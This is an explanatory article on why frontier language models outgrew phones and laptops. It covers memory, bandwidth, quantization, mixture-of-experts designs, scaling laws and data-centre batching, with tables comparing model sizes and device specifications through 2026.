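# Why generative models outgrew consumer hardware, and when frontier-scale models will run on personal devices

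## What does a device need in order to run a language model?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or sound after training on a large collection of existing examples. The best-known kind is the language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When someone types a question into a chatbot, their phone or laptop usually just sends it to a data centre, a building full of specialised computers, and displays the answer. Since about 2020, the strongest language models have run almost only in data centres because they became too large for the hardware people own.

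People who run a language model on their own device can use it without an internet connection, keep their text private, and avoid paying a company for each use. Apple (2026) advertised its newest desktop computers on similar grounds, promising "complete privacy" and no worry about "rising cloud costs". Whether a device can run a language model depends on what the model consists of and what a computer has to do to run it.

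### Parameters, tokens, training and inference

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers. Developers call these numbers parameters, or weights, and measure a model's size by how many it has. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM, from 2022, has 540 billion. Models that people commonly run on laptops have roughly one billion to a few tens of billions. The program that does the calculating is short by comparison, and nearly everything a model has learned about subjects such as French or chemistry is stored in its parameters.

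Training sets those values, which start out random. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. For a large model, this takes thousands of processors weeks or months. Further rounds of training then teach the model to answer questions.

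A phone only has to handle inference, which means running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to get output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on models that act as well as talk, says that the field long concentrated on what a model learns in training, and that learning during inference now plays an increasing role. A model that reasons at length, tries something and checks the result has to produce much more text per task than one that simply answers, so the speed of inference matters more.

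Models handle text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce a token, the computer turns the text so far into numbers and passes them through the model's layers, one after another. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its own parameters. The model then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one, usually with some randomness. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

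Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* reports how long phones take, in a standard test, to process a question of 1,024 tokens and write a reply of 256. The model developer Liquid AI takes the measurements on the phones themselves. A phone can process the question's tokens together because it has all of them at the start. It has to produce the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, so a 256-token reply takes about 256 passes through the model.

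Engineers call these two steps "prefill", which reads the prompt, and "decode", which generates the output (Willison, *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*). During prefill, the computer also stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. The cache takes up additional memory and grows with the length of the conversation.

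### Memory, bandwidth and arithmetic

A device must supply three things for all this.

A device needs enough memory to hold the model's parameters. Memory here means RAM, the fast working memory that a processor uses for its current task. People often confuse it with storage, which is much larger and slower and holds photos and apps. For example, the version of the Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra with 512 GB of storage has 12 GB of memory, according to Google Fi's *Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra*.

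It also needs memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from that memory. Because a processor can store very little on the chip itself, it must fetch the parameters from memory again for each new token. This usually determines how fast a personal device generates text.

The device also needs to do the model's multiplications and additions fast enough. A common approximation is two operations per parameter per token, so a model that uses all of its 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations for each token. Arithmetic speed matters most while the device is reading the prompt, because it processes many tokens at once. When Apple tested language models on its MacBook Pro laptops, it found that arithmetic speed limited the wait for the first token and memory bandwidth limited the speed of the tokens after it.

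### The storage rule

How much memory the parameters take follows from a simple formula:

**bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

A byte is eight bits, or binary digits. Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB. Engineers can shrink the model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which they call quantization. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes up 4 GB, but it loses some accuracy because a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number.

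Real programs need somewhat more memory than the formula gives. When Apple tested Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, with a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the model occupied 17.46 GB at 16 bits and 5.61 GB at 4 bits. Some of the extra memory holds the KV cache and other working data. At 4 bits, some also holds the scaling factors that convert the compressed parameters back into usable numbers. The formula therefore gives a minimum, and the extra gigabyte or so matters a lot on a phone but hardly at all on a big desktop.

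Turned around, the rule gives a handy shortcut. At 4 bits, each gigabyte of memory holds 2 billion parameters.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

So far we have assumed that a model uses every parameter for every token, as dense models such as GPT-3 and PaLM do. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design instead. Most of their layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. The parameters used to produce one token are called the active parameters.

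Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Macinchem's *Running Qwen3.5-397B on a M3 MacBook Pro* explains that each layer has 512 experts and uses 10 of them per token. Processing a token takes about 34 billion operations, at roughly two per active parameter, while a dense model of the same size would need nearly 800 billion.

The memory bill does not shrink in the same way. The router may pick different experts for the next token, so all of them have to be within reach. Apple's laptop tests included a fair illustration, with both models at 4 bits:

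- A dense Qwen model with 14 billion parameters took 9.16 GB, and the newest laptop in the test needed just under 10 seconds to produce the first token.
- A mixture-of-experts Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, took 17.31 GB and needed under 3 seconds.

The mixture-of-experts model was much quicker but needed almost twice the memory. That trade-off suits a data centre, where memory is plentiful, better than a phone. The total number of parameters determines whether the model fits in memory, while the number of active parameters has more to do with how fast it runs.

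A program can partly get around the memory requirement by leaving the experts in storage and fetching only those the router chooses. Macinchem reports that Daniel Woods, working with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, ran Qwen3.5-397B this way on a laptop with 48 GB of memory. Even at 4 bits each, the model's parameters take up about 199 GB, four times what the laptop could hold. It produced 5.74 tokens per second, about the speed at which people read. Woods also cut the number of experts per token from 10 to 4 and reported no loss of quality. This is one person's result on one model, and a dense model would gain far less from the method because it needs every parameter for every token. Still, it shows that with enough effort, a model too large for a device's memory can run on it, though more slowly.

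### What current devices offer

The table gives memory and bandwidth for typical devices at the end of 2026. The laptop figures come from Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications*, the graphics card figures from HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review*, and the server figures from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

| Device | Example | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
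| Flagship phone | iPhone 18 Pro | 12 GB | about 115 GB/s |
| Ordinary laptop | MacBook Pro with M6 chip | 16–32 GB | 153–170 GB/s |
| High-memory laptop | MacBook Pro with M5 Max chip | up to 128 GB | 614 GB/s |
| Desktop with a gaming graphics card | GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB on the card | up to 1,800 GB/s |
| High-memory desktop | Mac Studio with M5 Ultra chip | up to 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s |
| One data-centre server | DGX Rubin NVL8, eight processors | 2,300 GB | 160,000 GB/s |

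MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026) reports 12 GB of memory in both of Apple's new flagships, the same as in the previous year's, while the basic iPhone 17 has 8 GB. The Galaxy S26 Ultra also has 12 GB, except for the version with the most storage, which has 16 GB. Memory bandwidth has grown faster than capacity. Apple advertises 50 percent more bandwidth for the iPhone 18 Pro, and Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro debuts with 7-core GPU, 32-core Neural Engine* confirms that the comparison is with the previous generation. The iPhone 17 Pro has 76.8 GB/s, so the new phone should reach about 115 GB/s. Apple gives only the percentage, but this estimate is plausible because TweakTown lists 113.8 GB/s for the O3, a new phone chip from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

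A phone cannot give all of its memory to a language model, because the operating system and other apps need some of it. Artificial Analysis tests phones with 12 GB of memory and accepts only models that fit in 8 GB together with the KV cache for a text of about 8,000 tokens. By the shortcut above, 16 billion parameters at 4 bits would fill the 8 GB and leave no room for the cache, so the practical limit is lower. Laptops also lose some memory to other programs, but a smaller fraction.

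Among the larger machines, more memory does not always mean higher bandwidth. The RTX 5090, which NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* describes as the most powerful card in its gaming line, reads its memory about three times as fast as the high-memory laptop but has only a quarter as much. A model that fits in the card's memory will run very fast, but a larger one has to be kept partly in the computer's main memory, which the card can reach only through a much slower connection. Apple's computers avoid this problem because their general-purpose and graphics processors share one pool of memory, which is why they fill so much of the table. In August 2026 Apple said that the Mac Studio with the largest pool, 512 GB, would arrive in late October.

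The server has about 190 times the phone's memory and roughly 1,400 times its bandwidth. NVIDIA lists an even higher bandwidth, 176,000 GB/s, for another version of the same eight-processor design. The server also draws about 24 kilowatts. Artificial Analysis puts phones at 2 to 20 watts, so the server uses over a thousand times as much power as a phone at the top of that range. A data centre may hold thousands of such servers.

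### Three meanings of "running a frontier-scale model at home"

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. "Frontier-scale" is a looser term, and people who ask when a frontier-scale model will run at home can mean such different things that the answers are years apart, even for the same device.

Some people are asking about size, meaning when a device can run a model with as many parameters as GPT-3 or PaLM. Answering this mainly requires applying the storage rule to the table, regardless of the quality of the model's answers. The most expensive desktops can already run models this large. Apple (2026) says that its M5 Ultra chip can run models with "hundreds of billions of parameters", which is plausible because 512 GB can hold about a trillion parameters at 4 bits. A phone with 12 GB has far too little memory.

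Others mean ability, and want to know when a device will run a model as good as a particular past model, such as GPT-3. Developers keep finding better methods and training data that let a smaller model do what once took a larger one. A phone may therefore run a model as capable as an old one long before it has room for the old model's parameters. It is hard to decide what counts as a match, because a small model could well equal a much larger old one at mathematics while knowing far fewer facts. Artificial Analysis scores phone-sized models separately on knowledge, mathematics, scientific reasoning, following instructions and using tools.

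The most demanding meaning is parity, where a personal device runs models as good as the best of its day. That may never happen, because most improvements that help a small model also help a large one, and a data centre can always run a larger model than a laptop can. It therefore makes more sense to ask how many months or years the device lags behind the frontier, and whether that lag is shrinking, than to ask for a date. Apple runs these meanings together when it advertises "frontier-class AI models right on a user's desk". A desktop with 512 GB of memory has room for models of frontier scale, but how good its models are compared with the best in data centres depends on which ones people can download.

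## Why did models grow so much faster than the devices people own?

In 2019 an ordinary laptop could hold GPT-2, one of the largest language models when OpenAI announced it. Its 1.5 billion parameters take up 3 GB at 16 bits each. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, described in *Kimi K3*. Even at 4 bits each, those parameters fill about 1,400 GB, more than a hundred times the memory of a new iPhone.

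The table sets some well-known large models beside the memory of Apple's Pro phone and its cheapest MacBook Pro in the same year.

| Year | Model | Parameters | iPhone Pro | Cheapest MacBook Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 4 GB | 8 GB |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 6 GB | 8 GB |
| 2022 | PaLM | 540 billion | 6 GB | 8 GB |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 8 GB | 16 GB |
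| 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 12 GB | 16 GB |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 12 GB | 16 GB |
| **Growth per year, 2019–2022** | | 611% | 14% | 0% |
| **Growth per year, 2022–2026** | | 51% | 19% | 19% |
| **Growth per year, 2019–2026** | | 193% | 17% | 10% |

Apple's phones have more memory than most. The average phone sold in December 2025 had 8.4 GB, up from 7.4 GB a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025*. Phones already in use have less. In 2023, when the best iPhone had 6 GB, SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, put the most common iPhone at 3 GB. Microsoft set a 16 GB minimum for its AI-branded "Copilot" Windows laptops, according to Wccftech's *You Might Soon See 8GB Laptops Everywhere*, but a memory shortage has since pushed some manufacturers back towards 8 GB.

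Most of the gap opened from 2019 to 2022, when the models in the table grew 360-fold while the laptop's memory stayed the same. From 2022 to 2026 the models grew about fivefold and the memory of both devices doubled. The fivefold figure may be too low, because the companies with the strongest models mostly stopped publishing their sizes. Alan D. Thompson, who compiles data on language models, reports an estimate by Bojie Li of the company Pine AI that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Li tested how many facts each model could recall and compared the results with those of 89 models of known size. If the middle figure is right, the largest models have roughly doubled in size every year since PaLM. The range is too wide to be sure of that rate, but even the top of the range would mean much slower growth than before 2022.

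### Why bigger models were worth paying for

Before 2020, a developer thinking about a much larger model had to guess whether it would be worth the money. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI changed that with a set of experiments they published in January 2020. They trained many language models of different sizes, on different amounts of text, and measured each one's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. The loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew:

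**loss ∝ parameters^(−0.076)**

Doubling a model's parameters cuts the loss by about 5 percent, provided the model also has enough text to learn from. Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for the amount of text and for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Researchers call these curves scaling laws.

A 5 percent improvement is small, but developers could count on getting it again with the next doubling. They could train a few cheap models, plot the curve, and estimate how good an expensive one would be before paying to train it. Nobody could tell from the curve which new abilities a lower loss would bring, but models with lower loss tended to be better at almost everything.

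The scaling laws also gave developers a recipe for dividing up a budget. Training compute follows approximately from two quantities:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Two of the six operations run the model, and the other four work out how to adjust its parameters. A developer with ten times the compute can train a bigger model, use more text, or do some of both. For that increase, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model about 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much text. Under that recipe, most of any added compute went into more parameters, which fill up a device's memory.

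### Money, chips and time

Developers found the money for larger training runs. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020 (90 percent range of four- to sixfold), or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The cost of training grew more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 per year.

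Those two rates allow a rough split between the effects of extra spending and cheaper computation. If compute grows fivefold a year and cost grows 3.5-fold, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation as the year before. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared using logarithms, which attribute about 78 percent of the growth to extra spending and about 22 percent to cheaper computation.

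Epoch AI also broke the growth down by what the money bought, fitting a separate trend to each factor across 63 frontier models released since 2018. Each model was among the ten with the most training compute at the time.

| What changed | Growth per year | Approximate share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per training run | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

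These factors multiply to about 3.6, a little less than the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period, because developers disclosed different details for different models. Each factor's share of the growth depends slightly on the starting year. Measured from 2017, chip speed grew 1.6-fold per year. If the other rates stayed the same, faster chips would account for about a third of the growth, slightly more than longer training runs but less than additional chips.

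Even the 27 percent overstates what better technology contributed, since developers were also buying more expensive chips. NVIDIA's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The newer chip did 17 times as much computation per dollar, which made it a bargain for data centres, but few people would put a $34,000 chip in a home computer. Some of the gain came from using fewer bits per number. Chips have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can't go much lower.

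Chip performance per dollar is still improving, though in jumps. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Nearly all the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

Phones and laptops eventually benefit from improvements in chip technology, but not from pooling chips. If faster chips had been the only source of growth, training compute would have risen about eightfold in the six years since 2020, instead of 10,000-fold.

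The French company Mistral trained its Large 4 model on 4,000 NVIDIA chips for about two months, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. One of those chips alone would have needed more than six centuries, even if the model had fit in its memory. This was a fairly modest project, and the largest ones use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

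Phone owners only need to run models, and inference can be pooled in the same way as training. A data centre can spread a model's parameters over as many chips as necessary and split the cost among its users, so developers had no reason to stop at a size that fits in one device.

Technology companies' spending on computing has kept climbing, far faster than household budgets for laptops. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that it would reach $770 billion in 2026.

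Longer training runs may be the first of these sources to run out. A run that lasts too long produces a worse model than one that starts later with better chips and methods, and Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months. On current trends, frontier developers will reach it around 2027. They would then need to add chips faster to keep up the same pace, which would further favor those who can afford the most hardware.

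### Did better algorithms leave home computers behind?

Better AI methods alone would have narrowed the gap between models and consumer hardware, because algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from less compute or fewer parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold per year, with a range of two- to sixfold. If developers had only rebuilt GPT-3 every year, each version would have been cheaper and easier to run than the last, and personal devices would have caught up quickly.

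Developers used efficiency gains to build stronger models. With five times the compute and methods three times as efficient as a year earlier, a developer can train a model that would have needed 15 times the previous year's compute under the old methods. The leading companies have consistently chosen to do so. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices for running models on standard tests and concluded that much of the progress on advanced tests had been possible only with more expensive models.

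Prices at the low end of the market suggest how much customers save when a company passes its savings on. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 and $1 for GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026. Luna is also a far better model than GPT-3.

The common assumption has some merit. Better methods made each dollar of training go further, which probably encouraged companies to spend more. But that effect was indirect, and the methods themselves mostly made models easier to run at home.

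### Why growth slowed after PaLM

In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been using too much of their training compute on model size and too little on data. They trained over 400 models and found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on 3.2 times as much text. The best ratio was roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two.

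To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about the same compute. Kaplan and colleagues had been right that larger training runs produce better models, but their recipe put too much of the compute into model size.

PaLM came out too soon to benefit from the Chinchilla findings. Google trained its 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per parameter. Under the Chinchilla recipe of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. PaLM's training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have suited a model of about 145 billion parameters, just over a quarter of PaLM's size, trained on 2.9 trillion tokens. *Scaling AI: Cost and Performance of AI at the Leading Edge*,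 a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that trillion-parameter models had seemed imminent before Chinchilla. Afterwards, the top models often had fewer parameters than their predecessors.

Then ChatGPT brought in millions of users, and serving them became a major expense. Inference takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training, so once a company has served three times as many tokens as it trained on, it has done about as much arithmetic for inference as for training. A smaller model is cheaper to serve, so it makes sense to train it for far longer than even the Chinchilla recipe suggests and recover the extra cost later. Meta did this with Llama 3, training its 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for the Llama 2 model of the same size.

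Erdil (2024) argues in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that these pressures reversed the growth of frontier models for a while. He puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a widely repeated figure that OpenAI has not confirmed, and its successor GPT-4o at about 200 billion. He infers the GPT-4o figure from the model's speed and price. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while the older GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens per second and cost $30.

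Erdil says the estimate could be off by a factor of two, but models with published sizes support the same conclusion. By late 2024, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, outscored the original GPT-4 on an index of many tests.

Erdil gives two other reasons why models shrank. Developers had learned distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Models had also begun to reason at length before answering, sometimes writing ten hidden tokens for every one the user sees, and this favoured small, fast models.

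### How mixture-of-experts models resumed the growth

Serving costs depend mainly on a model's active parameters, so the mixture-of-experts design let developers start adding parameters again without using all of them to compute each token.

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the formula above, counting only active parameters, that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, not much more than PaLM, even though the model is nearly twice PaLM's size.

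Its successor, Kimi K3, has 896 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses 16 of them per token, so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. It is five times as large as PaLM but needs about a fifth of the arithmetic per token. Moonshot AI says this sparser design and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2.

Other developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have adopted the same approach. Mistral's Large 4, whose weights came out in October 2026, has 49 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model has 95 billion out of 2.4 trillion, and NVIDIA says it needs data-centre-scale computing to run.

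Mixture-of-experts saves arithmetic by using more memory, so it is an exception to the rule that better methods make models easier to run at home. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold per year while the world's capacity to produce them grows three- to fourfold, which gives companies a strong reason to keep using the method.

### The models people actually download

Most people who download models have not moved to larger ones as developers have built them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. It counted at most one download of a model per user per day. For data on size, it examined the 200 most downloaded models of each week.

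The mean size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, a 25-fold increase. The median grew from 326 million to 406 million, or about 12 percent per year, close to the growth rate of memory in the phones and laptops discussed above.

A few very large models account for the difference. One download of Kimi K2 adds as much to the average as about 2,500 downloads of a median-sized model. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a minority of well-equipped users moved up to very large models while most people's hardware improved only modestly.

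The match with device memory may be partly a coincidence. The figures cover every kind of model on the site, including small ones that only sort text or recognise images, and text generators made up a fifth of downloads in 2025. Many downloads also go to company servers. Comparing downloaded models with newly created ones is more informative because both sets of figures come from the same website. The average uploaded model was larger than the average downloaded one, and its size was rising much faster. Longpre and colleagues suggest that users may take more than a year to catch up with what developers build.

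## Why is memory the limit, rather than arithmetic?

Someone who picks a model small enough for their laptop still has to wait for its answers, and most of that wait comes from reading memory. Because the processor has to fetch the model's parameters again for every token it writes, its speed has a ceiling:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

For a dense model, the bytes read per token equal the model's size, as given by the storage rule. With a mixture-of-experts model, the processor reads only the active parameters. Either way, it also reads the KV cache, which is small in a short conversation.

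A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 GB. The Snapdragon 8 Elite, a Qualcomm chip for high-end Android phones, uses memory that runs at 5,300 MHz, according to *Phase Matters* (2026). This memory moves 8 bytes twice per cycle, or about 85 GB per second, so the phone can read the whole model about 21 times a second. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 15 GB at 4 bits, including scaling factors, according to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. A MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip can read this larger model about 41 times a second.

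The table compares these ceilings with measured speeds. The phone figure comes from Qualcomm's *Llama-v3-8B-Instruct*. The laptop figures come from oMLX's *Qwen3.6-27B*, where Mac users post their own results.

| Model and device | Bytes per token | Bandwidth | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B at 4 bits, Snapdragon 8 Elite phone | 4 GB | 85 GB/s | 21 | 15.0 |
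| Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits, M5 Max laptop | 15 GB | 614 GB/s | 41 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits, M5 Max laptop | 54 GB | 614 GB/s | 11 | 9.1 |

All three devices reached 70 to 80 percent of the ceiling, so reducing the formula's result by a quarter gives a decent estimate for well-tuned software. Other software can be much slower. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, chose settings that would keep a Galaxy S24 Ultra cool and got at most 12 tokens per second from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the formula gives a maximum of about 100.

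Qualcomm (2026) puts human reading speed at 4 to 7 tokens per second, so 15 tokens per second is comfortable for a chat but slow for long tasks. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B MLX* describes a test in which the 27-billion-parameter model wrote a web page showing a pagoda in a garden. On an M5 Max laptop, this took over nine minutes at 4 bits and 23 minutes at 16 bits.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

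Memory bandwidth matters much less while the computer is reading a question. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RooflineBench*, explain why by comparing the two jobs a chip has to do for each token it writes:

**arithmetic time = 2 × parameters ÷ operations per second**

**memory time = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bandwidth**

The chip can read parameters from memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower task sets the speed. At 16 bits, each parameter takes up two bytes and needs two operations, or one operation per byte. At 4 bits, it needs four operations per byte. Bi and colleagues calculated how many operations per byte five devices need to keep their arithmetic units busy. The results ranged from 9 for a Raspberry Pi 5, a tiny hobby computer, to 38 for an RTX 3090 gaming card. Apple's M1 Pro laptop chip needs 25, so its arithmetic units are idle at least 96 percent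 of the time when it generates text with a 16-bit model.

When the chip processes a prompt, it can use each parameter it fetches on many tokens. A 1,000-token prompt with 16-bit parameters involves about 1,000 operations per byte fetched, far more than any of these devices needs to keep its arithmetic units busy, so arithmetic becomes the limit.

Qualcomm's *Qwen3-8B* reports that a phone with the newer Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip takes up to 11.9 seconds to produce its first token, then writes 16 tokens per second. If the 11.9 seconds is for a prompt that fills the 4,096-token window, the phone reads about 340 tokens per second, so it does about 21 times as much arithmetic per second when reading as when writing.

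Two comparisons separate the effects of arithmetic and bandwidth. Apple tested six models on its M4 and M5 laptops. The M5 has new circuits for multiplication but only 28 percent more bandwidth. It produced the first token 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast as the M4, but later tokens 19 to 27 percent faster. The oMLX tests varied the model's size in bytes on the same type of chip. Reducing Qwen3.6-27B from 16 bits per parameter to 4 made it generate text 3.4 times as fast but process a 1,000-token prompt 18 percent more slowly, perhaps because the chip had to convert the compressed parameters back first.

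This is why the arithmetic speeds advertised for "AI chips" are a poor guide to how fast a model will generate text. *Phase Matters* reports that the Snapdragon's dedicated AI processor raised generation speed only 1.18-fold. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested a Raspberry Pi add-on chip advertised at 40 trillion operations per second. It generated 6.9 tokens per second with their 1.5-billion-parameter model, which requires only about 0.05 percent of the advertised speed. They attribute the slow generation mainly to the chip's memory bandwidth.

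### How much memory a long conversation takes

For each token in the conversation, every attention layer (the kind of layer that lets a model draw on earlier text) stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values. They make up the KV cache:

**cache bytes per token = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number**

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer (parallel copies of the attention calculation) and 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits per number, each token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes to the cache. An 8,000-token conversation takes about 1 GB. At 32,000 tokens the cache takes 4.2 GB, slightly more than the model's own parameters at 4 bits. Llama 3.1 8B has the same dimensions but accepts up to 128,000 tokens, which would take nearly 17 GB, more memory than any current iPhone has.

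The cache also slows the model down, because the processor has to read it for every new token. On the Snapdragon phone above, 32,000 tokens of conversation would cut the maximum speed from 21 tokens per second to about 10.

In practice the slowdown can be worse. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, running on a Galaxy S25 phone, wrote 17.2 tokens per second after a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and 11.4 after one of about 4,000. The extra bytes explain only about half of that drop. The rest probably comes from the attention arithmetic, since the test used the phone's general-purpose processor.

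### Why a data centre escapes the limit

A data centre has much faster memory than a personal device, and it also serves many users at once. Its chips can fetch a parameter once and use it to compute the next token for each user, which engineers call batching.

Pope, Douglas and colleagues measured the effect at Google in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), running the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM on 64 of the company's TPU v4 chips. In one test, each user sent 60 tokens and got 20 back. The speeds below are calculated from their published times for generating the reply.

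| Users at once | Time to write 20 tokens | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 s | 31 | 125 | 1% |
| 32 | 0.63 s | 32 | 1,020 | 6% |
| 256 | 1.11 s | 18 | 4,600 | 28% |
| 1,024 | 3.26 s | 6 | 6,280 | 39% |

Each person waited no longer with 32 users than with 4. With 256 users, the system produced 37 times as much text in the same time as it did with 4, and each person waited only 1.7 times as long.

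The benefit ends once there are enough users to keep the arithmetic units busy. Each TPU v4 chip can do 275 trillion operations per second and read 1,200 GB per second, or about 230 operations per byte read. With 16-bit weights, each user adds one operation per byte, so arithmetic becomes the limit at about 230 users. The measurements fit this fairly well, since going from 256 to 1,024 users nearly tripled the wait.

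At 16 bits, PaLM's parameters take up 1,080 GB. Splitting the work of reading them among 256 users comes to 4.2 GB per token, about the same as a phone reads to run an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, though PaLM is 67 times as large. Someone who owned all 64 chips and used them alone would get fast answers but leave about 99 percent of the arithmetic capacity unused. Sharing a large model is therefore much cheaper than owning one, even if the hardware costs the same.

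Users can't share a KV cache, because each has a different conversation. Pope and colleagues calculate that a model with over 500 billion parameters and standard attention would need 3 TB of cache, three times the size of its parameters, to serve 512 users with 2,048 tokens each. PaLM avoids most of this memory use because all its attention heads share one set of keys and values.

People at home can batch too, if they have several jobs to run at once. On the M5 Max laptop, sending four simultaneous requests to the 4-bit Qwen3.6-27B raised total output from 30.6 to 57.0 tokens per second, according to oMLX. That could help someone running several AI agents, but each request then runs at only about 14 tokens per second.

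### The memory wall

The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995, when they predicted that processors would increasingly have to wait for data. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, checked the prediction against about 20 years of server hardware:

| | Growth every two years | Total growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 3.0× | 60,000× |
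| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 100× |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4× | 30× |

Arithmetic speed thus grew about 600 times as much as memory bandwidth. Some of the growth in arithmetic speed came from using fewer bits per number. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold gain. The gap is smaller when the number of bits is fixed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

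Arithmetic speed has continued to grow faster than memory bandwidth in AI chips. *PAT* (2025) puts NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, at 139 operations per byte of bandwidth and the recent B200 at 312. A data centre can use the extra arithmetic by batching requests from more users, but a phone with one user is left with more idle arithmetic units.

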